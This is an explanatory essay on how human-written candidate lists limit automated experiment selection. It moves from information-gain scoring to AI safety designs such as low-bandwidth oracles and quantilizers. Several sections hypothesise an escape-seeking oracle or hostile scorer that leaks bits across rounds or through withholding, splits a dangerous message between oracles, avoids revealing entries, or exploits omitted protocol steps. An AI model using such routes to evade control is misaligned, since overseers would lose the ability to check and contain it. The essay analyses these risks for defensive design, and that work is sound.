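# Human-written lists of candidate experiments as a limit on automated experiment choice

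## Choosing from a list and writing the list

In automated experiment choice, a computer program chooses which experiment a laboratory should run next. The program estimates what each possible experiment would reveal about several hypotheses, then picks one. A person or a robot carries it out, and the result changes the estimates for the next round. Some programs only rate experiments that people have written down, while others write the experiments themselves. This difference affects how much a program can discover and how far its choices can lead to events its operators did not foresee.

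Suppose a laboratory's bacteria should produce an enzyme, but tests on the cells find no enzyme activity. The scientist in charge considers two explanations equally likely. Either the cells never make the protein, or they make it but it folds into the wrong shape and does not work.

The scientist can put this question to a model in two ways. One is to write down ten experiments, such as growing the cells at a lower temperature or repeating the activity test, and ask the model to rank them. The laboratory then runs the top-ranked experiment. With this method, the model cannot propose an experiment that is not on the list. The other way is to describe the problem, the chemicals in stock and the instruments on the bench, and ask the model for a protocol. The model may propose a standard test that the scientist forgot, or a procedure that nobody has ever run, which may be ingenious, meaningless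 or dangerous.

The ten written experiments form a *candidate list*, the finite set of experiments from which a system may choose. A *scorer* is a model that rates the experiments it is given and adds none. A *generator* is a model that writes the candidate experiments. A system also needs a *selection rule* that turns scores into a choice, for instance by picking the experiment with the highest score or by drawing one at random with probability proportional to its score.

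### What a scorer computes

A common score is *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses that an experiment is predicted to give. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it as a criterion for choosing experiments in 1956, according to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), and statisticians still use it widely. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, written H and counted in bits. For hypotheses with probabilities p,

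H = − Σ p log₂ p

Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.72 bits, and certainty gives zero. In the form that Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, set out, the expected information gain of an experiment e is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it:

EIG(e) = H(hypotheses) − Σ p(y | e) × H(hypotheses | y, e)

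To compute the sum over the possible results y, a program takes each result in turn, works out its probability, updates the hypotheses by Bayes' rule as if that result had occurred, and measures the remaining entropy. It then averages these entropies, weighting each by the probability of its result, and subtracts the average from the starting entropy.

The same quantity can be written as the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which hypothesis was true. This form shows why unpredictability from an erratic instrument does not raise the score. The result of a coin toss is very uncertain, but knowing the true hypothesis would not make it any easier to predict, so the two terms are equal and the score is zero.

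Three experiments on the enzyme problem illustrate the arithmetic. Experiment A breaks the cells open and tests for the protein with an antibody that binds to it. For simplicity, we assume this test is always correct. Experiment B grows the cells at a lower temperature, which often helps a protein fold, and then tests for activity. Experiment C repeats the original activity test.

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result if the protein misfolds | Chance of a positive result if the cells never make it | Average entropy left | Expected information gain |
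|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: look for the protein itself | 1 | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| B: grow the cells cooler, then test activity | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| C: repeat the activity test | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

For B, the overall probability of a positive result is one half. A positive result raises the probability of misfolding from 0.5 to 0.8, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A negative result lowers it to 0.2, which leaves the same amount. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.72, or 0.28 bits.

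With all three experiments on the list, a rule that takes the highest score picks A. A rule that draws in proportion to the scores picks A about 78 percent of the time and B about 22 percent, and never picks C. If the scientist did not think of the antibody test, both rules pick B, and the laboratory expects to gain 0.28 bits from a run when the antibody test could have given it 1.

Repeating B recovers some of the lost information but takes more runs. Two independent runs of B together give 0.46 bits, less than twice 0.28, because the second run partly duplicates the information from the first. Each positive result multiplies the odds in favour of misfolding by four, and each negative result divides them by four. A laboratory that repeats B until one kind of result leads the other by four ends with odds of 256 to 1, after between six and seven runs on average, whereas one run of A would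 have settled the question. If the list contained only C, repeating it would not help.

B scores 0.28 bits whether or not A is on the list. A careful reader could still notice that 0.28 is a low top score, since an experiment can gain as much as the starting entropy, which is one bit here. Even the best experiment on the list would leave most of the question open. But the reader cannot learn from the scores whether a better experiment exists, or what it would be.

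Even with a good list, the scores are only as good as the hypotheses behind them. Rainforth and colleagues note that the method's effectiveness depends on how well the underlying model matches the process that produces the data, and that heuristic choices can do better where nobody can build an accurate model. For example, Experiment C scores zero because both hypotheses predict no activity. If the original test had used a spoiled reagent, a repeat with fresh reagent could show activity, and the scientist would learn that both explanations were wrong. The calculation gives that possibility no weight because neither hypothesis allows for it.

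### Designing, selecting and inventing an experiment

Leaving A off the list is a failure of imagination rather than calculation, and the theory of experiments has helped much less with imagination. Ross King's robot scientists, Adam and Eve, were among the first machines to run their own cycles of experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes between designing, selecting and inventing, three tasks that are often grouped together as "experimental design".

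Designing an experiment, in the conventional sense, means deciding how to allocate, control and replicate a known intervention and a known measurement. King gives the example of a fertiliser trial in which the treated plants grow in one soil and the untreated plants in another, so nobody can separate the effect of the fertiliser from that of the soil. In the enzyme laboratory, a designer would decide how many flasks to keep at each temperature and add a culture known to produce working enzyme, to show that the activity test can detect it.

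Selecting means choosing which experiment to run next from a predefined list, or from a family of experiments that differ only in their settings. This is the scorer's task, and expected information gain is one of several scores in use. Laboratories that want the best catalyst or the highest yield more often use Bayesian optimisation, which balances testing conditions that seem likely to perform well against testing those for which the model's predictions are uncertain. King would also count running time, scarce samples, the chance of failure and safety risks in the value of an experiment. Finding the cheapest complete sequence of experiments is computationally intractable in general, so practical systems plan only one or a few steps ahead.

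Inventing an experiment means starting from a hypothesis, background knowledge, a stock of materials and a description of what the laboratory can do, and producing a valid protocol whose possible results would distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. King breaks this into stages: derive an observable difference between the hypotheses, find an intervention and a measurement that would reveal it, and then build a sequence of physical actions that introduces no confounding factor. In the enzyme case, the observable difference is whether the cell contains misfolded protein or never made the protein at all, which an antibody can reveal. The physical steps are to open the cells, spread out their proteins and apply the antibody. Someone who reasons this way arrives at experiment A without seeing it on a list. King finds that relatively little research has addressed this task directly.

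King claims more broadly that every existing system still works within limits of this kind. The systems draw their actions from what he calls a "small, stereotyped and human-defined vocabulary". An *experimental vocabulary* is the set of kinds of intervention and measurement from which experiments can be built. Many automated laboratories choose only temperatures, concentrations, compositions and similar settings. The choice may be fully automatic, but people have already decided what the system can vary and measure.

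A vocabulary can be narrow even when the list built from it is long. Suppose the enzyme laboratory writes down six temperatures, eight additives, five growth media and four harvest times, and ends every experiment with the activity test. These 23 settings combine into 960 experiments. This is a *combinatorial list*, a large set of experiments made by combining a few short human-written lists. None of the 960 tests for the protein itself, so experiment A still cannot be chosen, just as it could not be from the list of ten.

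King supports the claim with examples rather than a count, and it depends partly on what counts as new. He grants that agents built on large language models can search instrument manuals and propose whole procedures, but says that they generally recombine operations already described in their documentation or training data. The same is true of much human laboratory work. Experiment A would be a recombination for any biologist who knows about antibodies, and it would still settle the question. The limit King describes matters most when the system can't arrive at the decisive measurement by recombining operations it already has. His examples are the measurements that the telescope, the cloud chamber and DNA sequencing first made possible.

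King also distinguishes autonomy from achievement. On his scale from 0 to 5, a level 3 system selects and runs experiments within a question and a set of actions that people have defined, while a level 5 system can create new experimental methods. But a level 3 system may make an important discovery, and a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work. A system's level therefore doesn't show how much a human-written list limits what it achieves, which has to be assessed case by case.

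### Drawing from a pool and composing a query

Machine-learning researchers faced the same choice decades ago in *active learning*, where a program selects which examples should be given correct answers, or labels. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes two relevant methods. In *pool-based selection*, the program rates the examples in a large, usually fixed, unlabelled collection and requests labels for the best ones. In *query synthesis*, it creates its own example and requests a label for it.

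Choosing well from a pool can improve results considerably. Settles trained a program to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, using a pool drawn from 2,000 documents. After 30 labels, a program that asked about the posts it was least sure of classified 81 percent correctly, against 73 percent for one that asked about posts at random. Both programs used the same pool, so the whole gain came from how the posts were chosen. Every question was sensible because each concerned a post that a person had written.

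Query synthesis, in which the algorithm composes its own questions, carries no such assurance. In 1991 Eric Baum proposed training neural networks this way in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, and he expected that a human expert could answer the questions for most problems of interest. In tests on artificial problems, where the target was a second neural network with randomly chosen weights, a version of the method learned quickly and consistently. For the larger targets, Baum and Lang report that after 150 hours of computing their conventionally trained networks were stuck at solutions that fitted only 90 percent of the training data.

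Then, in 1992, Baum and Kevin Lang tried the method on handwritten characters, with people giving the answers. Settles recounts that many of the images the algorithm composed were artificial hybrids with no recognisable symbol. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical one as a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. The people labelling these images answered very inconsistently, and the attempt failed.

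The algorithm queried blurs because a classifier is least certain about examples on the border between two categories, so reliable labels there would improve it the most. But people are unreliable at those borders, as Angluin and colleagues point out, citing cognitive psychology. In terms of the enzyme example, the algorithm chose the blurs as if they were experiments like A, but they were closer to C. A human-written list would have kept the blurs out. Apart from safety, such lists are useful because whoever writes an entry has usually asked whether its result would mean anything.

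In a physical experiment, a yeast culture grows or fails to grow in a mixture of nutrients whether or not the mixture looks natural to a biologist. Settles therefore considered query synthesis promising for automated science, citing King's yeast robot, which composed combinations of growth medium and mutant strain. King places the same line of robots among the machines that choose within a human vocabulary. Both descriptions are right, because the robot composed each experiment instead of picking it from a ready-made list, but people had fixed the ingredients it could use.

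Newer systems often combine a generator that proposes experiments with a scorer that rates them. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models how people learn a hidden rule in the game Zendo by building arrangements of coloured shapes and hearing whether each one fits the rule. The number of possible experiments is infinite, so a language model proposes a finite number and a program scores these by expected information gain. In a shopping task, where the experiments are questions to a customer, the combination asked more informative questions than a language model working from prompts alone and was more likely to find the product the customer wanted.

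*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) divides the work the same way in a game of Twenty Questions about animals. A language model writes up to fifteen yes-or-no questions, and the program scores them. The model is instructed to write questions that split the remaining animals into two roughly equal groups, so much of the choosing happens before scoring starts.

The hypotheses can also narrow a machine-written list. *BED-LLM* (2025) compares two ways of prompting a model for questions, one that gives it only the conversation so far and one that also gives it a pool of current hypotheses to divide. The pool leads to informative questions when the hypotheses are discrete, such as a set of animals, but works less well when they are complex and overlap. Using the pool also carries a risk that the questions will fit the sampled hypotheses too closely. Similarly, a model given only the two enzyme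 explanations could write fifteen tests to separate them and none that would expose a spoiled reagent.

All these systems choose from a finite list, and some of the lists are barely longer than the scientist's list of ten. A short list is therefore not evidence that a person wrote or checked it.

### Which part of agency a list restricts

People limit an automated system's experiments partly for convenience and partly out of caution. Knowing what makes a system able to cause trouble helps us judge how much protection a list provides. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts, each of which comes in degrees.

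*Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions that a system is able to take. *Goal-directedness* is a drive towards some outcomes over others. A chess program is goal-directed because it selects moves that lead to a win, whereas a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities does not favour any category. It is possible to have one of these properties without the others. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but have no affordances. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers of loss of control they are concerned about, so removing any one would deal with most of those dangers. They apply the argument to Scientist AI, their proposal for a non-agentic system that generates theories and estimates the probabilities of answers. Researchers could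 turn its predictions into designs for experiments.

A candidate list restricts the scorer's affordances. This lowers the system's *effective agency*, meaning how much its choices can change what happens in the world, but does not change the scorer's intelligence or remove any goals it may have picked up in training. The approach is attractive because nobody has to look inside the model to get the benefit. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar restriction for narrow AI agents, whose actions could be confined to their own speciality, such as operating the robotic equipment of a drug-discovery laboratory.

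Faulty training could lead a scorer to favour results that leave the enzyme question open. It could then rank C first and waste a run, and if it did so every week, the laboratory would make no progress until someone became suspicious. But no single choice can do more harm than the worst of the ten experiments, and the scientist has read all ten. A generator with the same fault could write a protocol that no one has considered, and the laboratory's safety would then depend on whoever or whatever checks the protocol before the robot starts.

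The restriction has gaps that matter for real laboratories. An entry may itself be hazardous, in which case shortening the rest of the list does not help. A series of choices also allows far more possibilities than a single one. Ten rounds with ten options each allow ten billion sequences, and a scientist who approved the ten experiments did not thereby approve every sequence. King warns that an automated laboratory can combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence.

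An AI system that ranks experiments from a human-written list can still influence the scientist who reads its output. Bengio and colleagues observe that even a system on an isolated computer keeps some affordances, because it can affect its human operators. A bare ranking of ten experiments gives the system little opportunity to do this. But if it also writes a paragraph to justify each rank, it can include suggestions that were never on the list, and the scientist may act on them. So the restriction works only if the system's whole output is confined to the list.

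It also matters which component acts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later study of the Scientist AI framework, separates the predictor from the code or people that act on its predictions. In a laboratory, the scorer may only supply numbers, while a selection rule uses them to choose an experiment and a robot runs it. It is easier for a person to understand that rule by reading a few lines of code than by inferring it from the behaviour of a trained network.

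### The list's size and its source

The size and source of a candidate list can vary independently. The size is the number of experiments the system can choose from. The source is what wrote the entries, which may be a person working by hand, a program that combined short human lists, or a model. In the enzyme laboratory, the size and source are as follows.

| Candidate list | Size | Source | Can it contain the antibody test? |
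|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist's own experiments | 10 | A person | Only if the scientist thinks of it |
| Every combination of temperature, additive, medium and harvest time | 960 | A program, from 23 settings that a person wrote | No |
| Experiments that a model proposes | 15 | A model | Yes, if the model proposes it |

The longest of these lists is the only one certain to miss the best experiment. The model's list may include it, but may also include an experiment the scientist would never have allowed. A person has time to check all fifteen entries on that list. They may not have time to read 960, although someone who knows the 23 settings has a fair idea of what the combinations contain. For each system, then, one needs to know how many experiments it could choose from and who decided what they could be.

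## An oracle limited to a short list of answers

The argument that a short candidate list makes an AI system safer comes from work on *oracles*, AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions. A clever enough answer might still persuade the people reading it to release the system from this confinement. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs meant to prevent this while still giving useful answers. One of them, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, must pick its answer from a fixed list. If the answers are experiments, this oracle serves as both the scorer and the selection rule.

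### Removing the dangerous answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises reward, escape brings the highest reward possible, and at least one of the answers it could write would lead to its release. An oracle free to write anything will then write such an answer. Real systems may be nothing like this, but a method that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe under milder ones.

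In the low-bandwidth design, the operators draw up a list L of allowed answers and leave out anything that might lead to escape. In the extreme case, L contains only "yes" and "no". Escape would still bring the oracle the most reward, but no answer on the list lets it escape, so it gets the most reward available by answering well.

Operators can draw up L by inspecting every entry and keeping those they know or strongly suspect to be safe. If they want the oracle to answer in its own words, they can instead estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones. A five-bit limit, for example, would let the oracle give any of 32 answers. Limiting length helps little with experiments, because a message as short as "Entry 7" makes the robot carry out whatever entry 7 describes, so a laboratory has to rely on inspection.

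The oracle also needs a reward that depends on what happens after it answers. Suppose L names the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names a company, its users act on the answer, the week passes, and the oracle receives

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank that the chosen company reached. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. With 1,000 companies, naming the tenth best earns 0.991.

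Armstrong had earlier described much the same arrangement under the name *selective oracle*. It names one of 1,000 stocks, and a year later its operators type in that stock's rank, which the oracle tries to minimise. The operators never have to define what makes an answer true. Armstrong (2015), in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, added that a fixed list gives an exact standard of comparison, because a program picking at random would name any given stock with probability 1/1000. (A WBE is a whole-brain emulation, a simulated person. Armstrong had first wanted to use one to define a normal answer.) He also suggested that people online could submit the answers. The AI would select the best one, or a random draw would decide if nobody had switched the AI on.

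In the comments on that post, Ryan Carey called multiple choice with human-suggested options the most obvious way to avoid unhumanlike behaviour. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought operators could control side effects more directly, without limiting themselves to "essentially multiple-choice questions". Under his scheme, they would discard the AI's output in a small share of runs and penalise the AI if an observer could tell those runs from runs in which it was off. They would also penalise it if an observer could tell its output from a human's. This would allow a much wider range of answers, but it would protect only against differences the observer could notice. With a list, the operators can read every possible answer before switching the system on.

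Rewarding a choice of research is harder than rewarding a choice of stock. After a year, the performance of all 1,000 stocks is known, but a laboratory that ran one experiment does not know what the others would have shown. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a list of research projects and suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random from the list. The oracle's reward is how much better its choice did than the random one, and this judgement can be entirely subjective. Armstrong applied the same idea to choosing among a million AI safety projects in *Contest*, his 2019 offer of $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles. The enzyme laboratory could run the oracle's choice and a random experiment each week and compare how much each reduced the uncertainty, though this would double the number of runs.

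Some questions are unsuitable because the oracle's answer can change the outcome it is predicting. If investors hear that an oracle has named a stock, they may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke want questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears the oracle's reply. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle then causes the outcome instead of predicting it. Most experiments easily meet Armstrong and O'Rourke's requirement. For example, naming the antibody test doesn't affect whether the cells make the protein.

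The design also requires the reward to be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle must try to maximise only the reward for its next answer and not care about the state of the world many questions later. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to escape. This condition is in some tension with the pessimism of the other assumptions, because nobody can make a system's goals short-term by editing its list. If training has produced a system with longer-term goals, the safety argument applies to a single choice but much less to a sequence of choices.

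### How much a choice can carry

"Low-bandwidth" refers to the amount of information in the oracle's answer. One choice among N entries carries at most log₂ N bits, and T rounds carry at most T log₂ N. With 20 entries, one choice carries up to 4.3 bits, and 50 rounds carry up to 216 bits. At eight bits a character, that is 27 characters, enough for a short command or web address if someone or something decoded it. A generator that writes a one-page protocol of 3,000 characters can put up to 24,000 bits into a single answer.

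The total number of bits grows much faster with the number of rounds than with the length of the list. Doubling a 20-entry list adds one bit per round, or 50 bits over 50 rounds, whereas doubling the number of rounds to 100 adds 216 bits. Even the enzyme laboratory's list of 960 combinations would carry at most 495 bits over 50 rounds.

These figures assume that the system returns only one name. A full ranking of 20 experiments has 20! possible orders, so it can carry up to 61 bits. A batch of five experiments chosen from the 20 can carry up to 13.9 bits. If the system may also decline to answer, declining counts as another entry on the list. A reader of *how to safely use an optimizer*, a proposal for getting useful work from an untrustworthy system, pointed out that a system free to withhold answers sends up to one bit with every query, and that operators should fix the delivery time so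 that delays carry no information. A laboratory that wants the protection of a low-bandwidth oracle should therefore have simple software read the scores and show people only the top entry.

Counting entries also overstates the system's influence when several entries lead to the same result. *Empowerment* allows for this. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what happens afterwards:

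Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(action; outcome)

The mutual information I has the same form as expected information gain, with the action in place of the hypothesis. Empowerment is the maximum of I over every possible way of choosing actions, so it measures what an agent could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that this can differ from what the agent actually does.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment informally as the logarithm of the effective number of different outcomes an agent can bring about. It is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does. They computed it for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, with six possible actions at each step. Three steps allow 216 sequences of actions, which would give 7.8 bits if each led to a different outcome. Across the states they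 plotted, empowerment was only about 2.2 to 4 bits, equivalent to about 5 to 16 distinct outcomes, because walls block some moves, a fifth of the moves go in a random direction, and many routes end on the same square.

If all 100 experiments on a list leave the laboratory in the same position, the chooser has zero bits of influence, or empowerment. If one of the 100 instead uses up an irreplaceable sample, the chooser has one bit, the same as if the list held only that experiment and one of the others. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the upper limit over T steps as T log₂ of the number of actions. The length of a list therefore caps empowerment, but the actual figure may be far lower.

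Empowerment doesn't measure whether outcomes are good or bad. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it can be arbitrarily large over details irrelevant to every goal a person might hold. The list of 960 combinations may give nearly ten bits of influence over how a flask of bacteria grows, which few people outside the laboratory would care about. A choice between destroying the bacteria and releasing them into a river carries one bit. Empowerment also includes only influence the agent can sense, as Jung and colleagues note. If an experiment contaminates a drain that no instrument monitors, that adds nothing to the figure. A low number of bits is therefore some evidence that a chooser has little control, but not that the worst entry on the list is mild.

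### How likely a list is to contain a harmful entry

The severity of the harm depends on the entries, and a longer list is more likely to include a harmful one. Suppose that each of the N entries independently has a 0.001 probability of being harmful, and that the chooser is hostile and will find and pick a harmful entry if there is one. The probability of harm is then the probability that the list contains at least one harmful entry, which is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. The last column of the table assumes that someone has checked the list and removed 90 percent of the harmful entries.

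| Entries on the list | Most bits in one choice | Chance of a harmful entry | Chance after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 960 | 9.9 | 62% | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 99.995% | 63% |

If the experiment were chosen at random, the chance of running a harmful one would be 0.1 percent for all four lists. A longer list is more dangerous here only because a hostile chooser can search all of it.

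The check helps short lists much more than long ones. To lower the risk from the list of 10,000 to 2 percent, the risk from an unchecked list of 20, a reviewer would have to catch 99.8 percent of the harmful entries. The reviewer would also have less time for each entry, because at 15 minutes each, a list of 20 takes five hours and a list of 10,000 takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

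Independence is a strong assumption, and it is usually wrong for combinatorial lists. The 960 combinations come from only 23 settings. If harm came only from individual settings, each dangerous with probability 0.001, the chance of a harmful entry would be 2.3 percent instead of 62 percent, and a reviewer could find the danger by checking 23 items. Some hazards do come from combinations, such as an additive that is safe when cool but gives off a toxic gas when warm, so the true risk is between these two figures. It depends on the number of separate ways something can go wrong, which can be far smaller than the number of entries.

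A long list can cause trouble even when the chooser is not hostile, because scores contain errors, and the longer the list, the more likely it is that the highest score is due to an error. *Best-of-N* selection, a common method with language models, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), as N grows, the method becomes more likely to select outputs on which the score and the true value disagree. The benefit of a longer list also grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that if the values follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N rises only about as fast as the square root of 2 log N.

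There is also no reason to expect the rate of 0.001 to carry over from human-written lists to everything a generator might write. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, argues that a large and sufficiently rich space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies. The set of all possible laboratory protocols is such a space, but a list of twenty experiments that a biologist wrote for an enzyme problem almost certainly is not.

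### Quantilizers and the best-of-N bound

Operators can also reduce the risk by changing the selection rule. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution over actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a person would be to take each one. It then ranks the actions by expected usefulness and draws at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action.

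According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 10 times that of drawing from the original distribution if q is a tenth, and at most 100 times if q is a hundredth. Drawing only from the top tenth can multiply the probability of any action by at most ten, so the tenfold limit holds even if every costly action is in that tenth. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves more.

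A short list gives the same kind of guarantee. Picking the best of 20 equally weighted entries is quantilizing with q = 1/20, so the expected harm is at most 20 times that of a random pick. In the table, a random pick from a list of 20 has a 0.1 percent chance of doing harm, and a hostile pick has a 2.0 percent chance.

A random draw can partly offset the added risk of a long list. A list of 10,000 entries contains about ten harmful ones on average. Suppose a hostile scorer puts all ten at the top, but the laboratory's own software draws one experiment at random from the top 500. The chance of a harmful experiment is then 10 in 500, or 2 percent, the same as for the list of 20. But the best experiment also has only a 1 in 500 chance of being drawn.

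Over many rounds, however, the short list is safer. A list of 20 that starts with no harmful entry never gains one, so the risk of ever running a harmful experiment stays at 2 percent. With the long list, the laboratory takes a new 2 percent risk each round, and after 50 rounds the chance of at least one harmful experiment is 64 percent. MIRI says quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

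*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one, and asks where a trustworthy heap comes from. For a human-written list of candidate experiments, it comes from the people who wrote the entries. That answer may be disappointing, but it at least makes clear who could have made a mistake. The survey also cautions that lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

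For best-of-N selection, researchers usually measure how far the choice has moved from a single random draw. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the outputs the new rule returns, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new rule makes each one. Several papers had given its value as

log N − (N − 1)/N

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper limit. It gives 2.05 nats for N = 20 and 8.21 for N = 10,000. The true figure can be much smaller. In their example, a model produces one of two outputs with equal probability and the score favours one of them. However many times the program draws, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the most that selection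 can do is turn an even chance into a certainty. The formula is close to the truth when each output is so rare that the N draws are unlikely to contain duplicates. As with empowerment, many draws with few distinct results give selection little to work with.

A small divergence can accompany a large increase in danger. Suppose a generator writes a harmful protocol once in every thousand draws, and a hostile scorer picks from 20. The chance of a harmful protocol rises from 0.1 to 2.0 percent, almost twentyfold. If outputs are sorted only into harmful and harmless, the divergence is just 0.04 nats, because the change affects so few outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that distance from the starting distribution is not enough to rank systems by vulnerability, and that best-of-N's chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's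 initial frequency and the number of draws.

Other measures give more weight to such rare, large shifts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives limits for one family of these measures, the Rényi divergences. The more a measure concentrates on the largest shift, the closer its limit gets to log N, which corresponds to the N-fold increase that applies to quantilizers. For safety, this factor of N is more informative than the average, because one harmful protocol can outweigh many harmless ones.

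### Repeated choices, avoided entries and missing steps

The factor of N applies to a single choice from a list in which any harm from one entry doesn't depend on the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers that are safe individually may be unsafe in pairs. In their example, operators are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

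Two experiments that are each safe can be dangerous in sequence, for example if the first leaves behind a flask of solvent and the second heats the bench. Two rounds with a list of 20 entries allow 400 ordered pairs. If each pair independently had a 0.001 probability of being dangerous, a hostile chooser would have a 33 percent chance of finding a dangerous one. The true rate is probably much lower in a well-run laboratory, but nobody can work it out by reviewing the 20 entries individually. A batch carries the same risk, and because all its experiments start together, nobody can look at one result before starting another experiment.

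Armstrong and O'Rourke reply that the operators should check the first oracle's answer, give it its reward and end the episode before asking the second question. A laboratory could similarly run one experiment, inspect the result and clear away everything it produced before starting the next. This works well for separate tests, but many investigations build on material from earlier rounds, and learning from one round to the next is the purpose of automated experiment choice. In those cases the laboratory can limit the number of rounds between reviews. Five rounds with 20 entries each allow 3.2 million sequences and carry at most 22 bits. A person can't read that many sequences in advance, but can easily read the one that took place before allowing another five rounds. Writing new lists brings back the original risk, however. A laboratory that writes 20 new entries for each of 50 rounds has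 written 1,000 entries, with a 63 percent chance that at least one is harmful.

A system can also do damage by avoiding an entry, even if every entry on the list is safe. In the discussion of *Contest*, one reader imagined an oracle asked to choose among several courses of action, one of which would stop a dangerous AI from arising. If the oracle stands to gain from that AI, it will recommend something else. A scorer in the enzyme laboratory could likewise keep ranking low the one experiment that would expose a fault in its own predictions. The random comparison that Armstrong and O'Rourke use for rewards is also a good defence against this. If the laboratory also runs one entry drawn at random from the 20 in each round, it has a 92 percent chance of running any given entry at least once in 50 rounds, however low the scorer ranks it.

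Some people want more answers than anyone can write or read. *how to safely use an optimizer* proposes using a randomly chosen function to mark one possible output in every m as allowed, so that no person has to write or inspect the list. The system must then find a satisfactory output among the allowed ones. If there are a trillion satisfactory protocols, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and m is a million, the chance that any dangerous one is allowed is at most 0.1 percent, and about a million satisfactory ones remain. The method depends on dangerous outputs being rare among the satisfactory ones, and on the operators having some idea of how many there are of each. It becomes unsafe if the system falsely reports finding nothing until the operators relax the restriction.

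A critic of the proposal replied that dangerous plans may not be rare, because plans are often dangerous through what they leave out. In the critic's example, an oracle produces a sound plan for curing cancer that happens to store its files in a database that still has its default password, and strangers download the oracle itself. Nothing in the plan looks suspicious. A single bit of influence would be enough to do serious harm if it let the oracle choose between two respectable databases, one of which has a history of insecure default settings. Another reader answered that an oracle left with two randomly selected plans can only pick one. It cannot choose which detail of a plan to control, so deciding something as important as the database would take far more than one bit. The proposal's author agreed, and also thought that ordinary security measures, such as keeping the oracle's computer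 off the internet, would prevent this particular accident.

A human-written list lacks the randomness in that answer, and two of its entries may well differ in the most important step. A reviewer who looks only for dangerous steps would approve both databases, as well as a protocol that omits the instruction to sterilise the waste. Checking an entry therefore includes asking what the robot will do where the entry gives no instruction.

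## Adam, a robot scientist with one kind of experiment

The low-bandwidth oracle is only a proposed design, but real machines have worked under similar limits for two decades. Ross King's group in Aberystwyth, Wales, built the first of them to find out what yeast genes do. A partly manual robot produced results in 2004, and a fully automated successor followed in 2009. The group named the second machine Adam, though King now uses the name for both. Each robot chose its own experiments, but only of one kind. It put a yeast strain into a liquid with certain nutrients and measured whether, or how well, the yeast grew.

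### From a model of yeast to a growth test

The loop starts with a model of what biologists already know. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes the model as a network written in the logic programming language Prolog. Each point in the network is a metabolite, a chemical that the cell makes or uses, and each arrow is a reaction that an enzyme carries out. The 2004 model covered the pathway to tryptophan, tyrosine and phenylalanine, three amino acids that yeast needs to grow. It predicted that a strain would grow if the arrows led from the supplied nutrients to all three.

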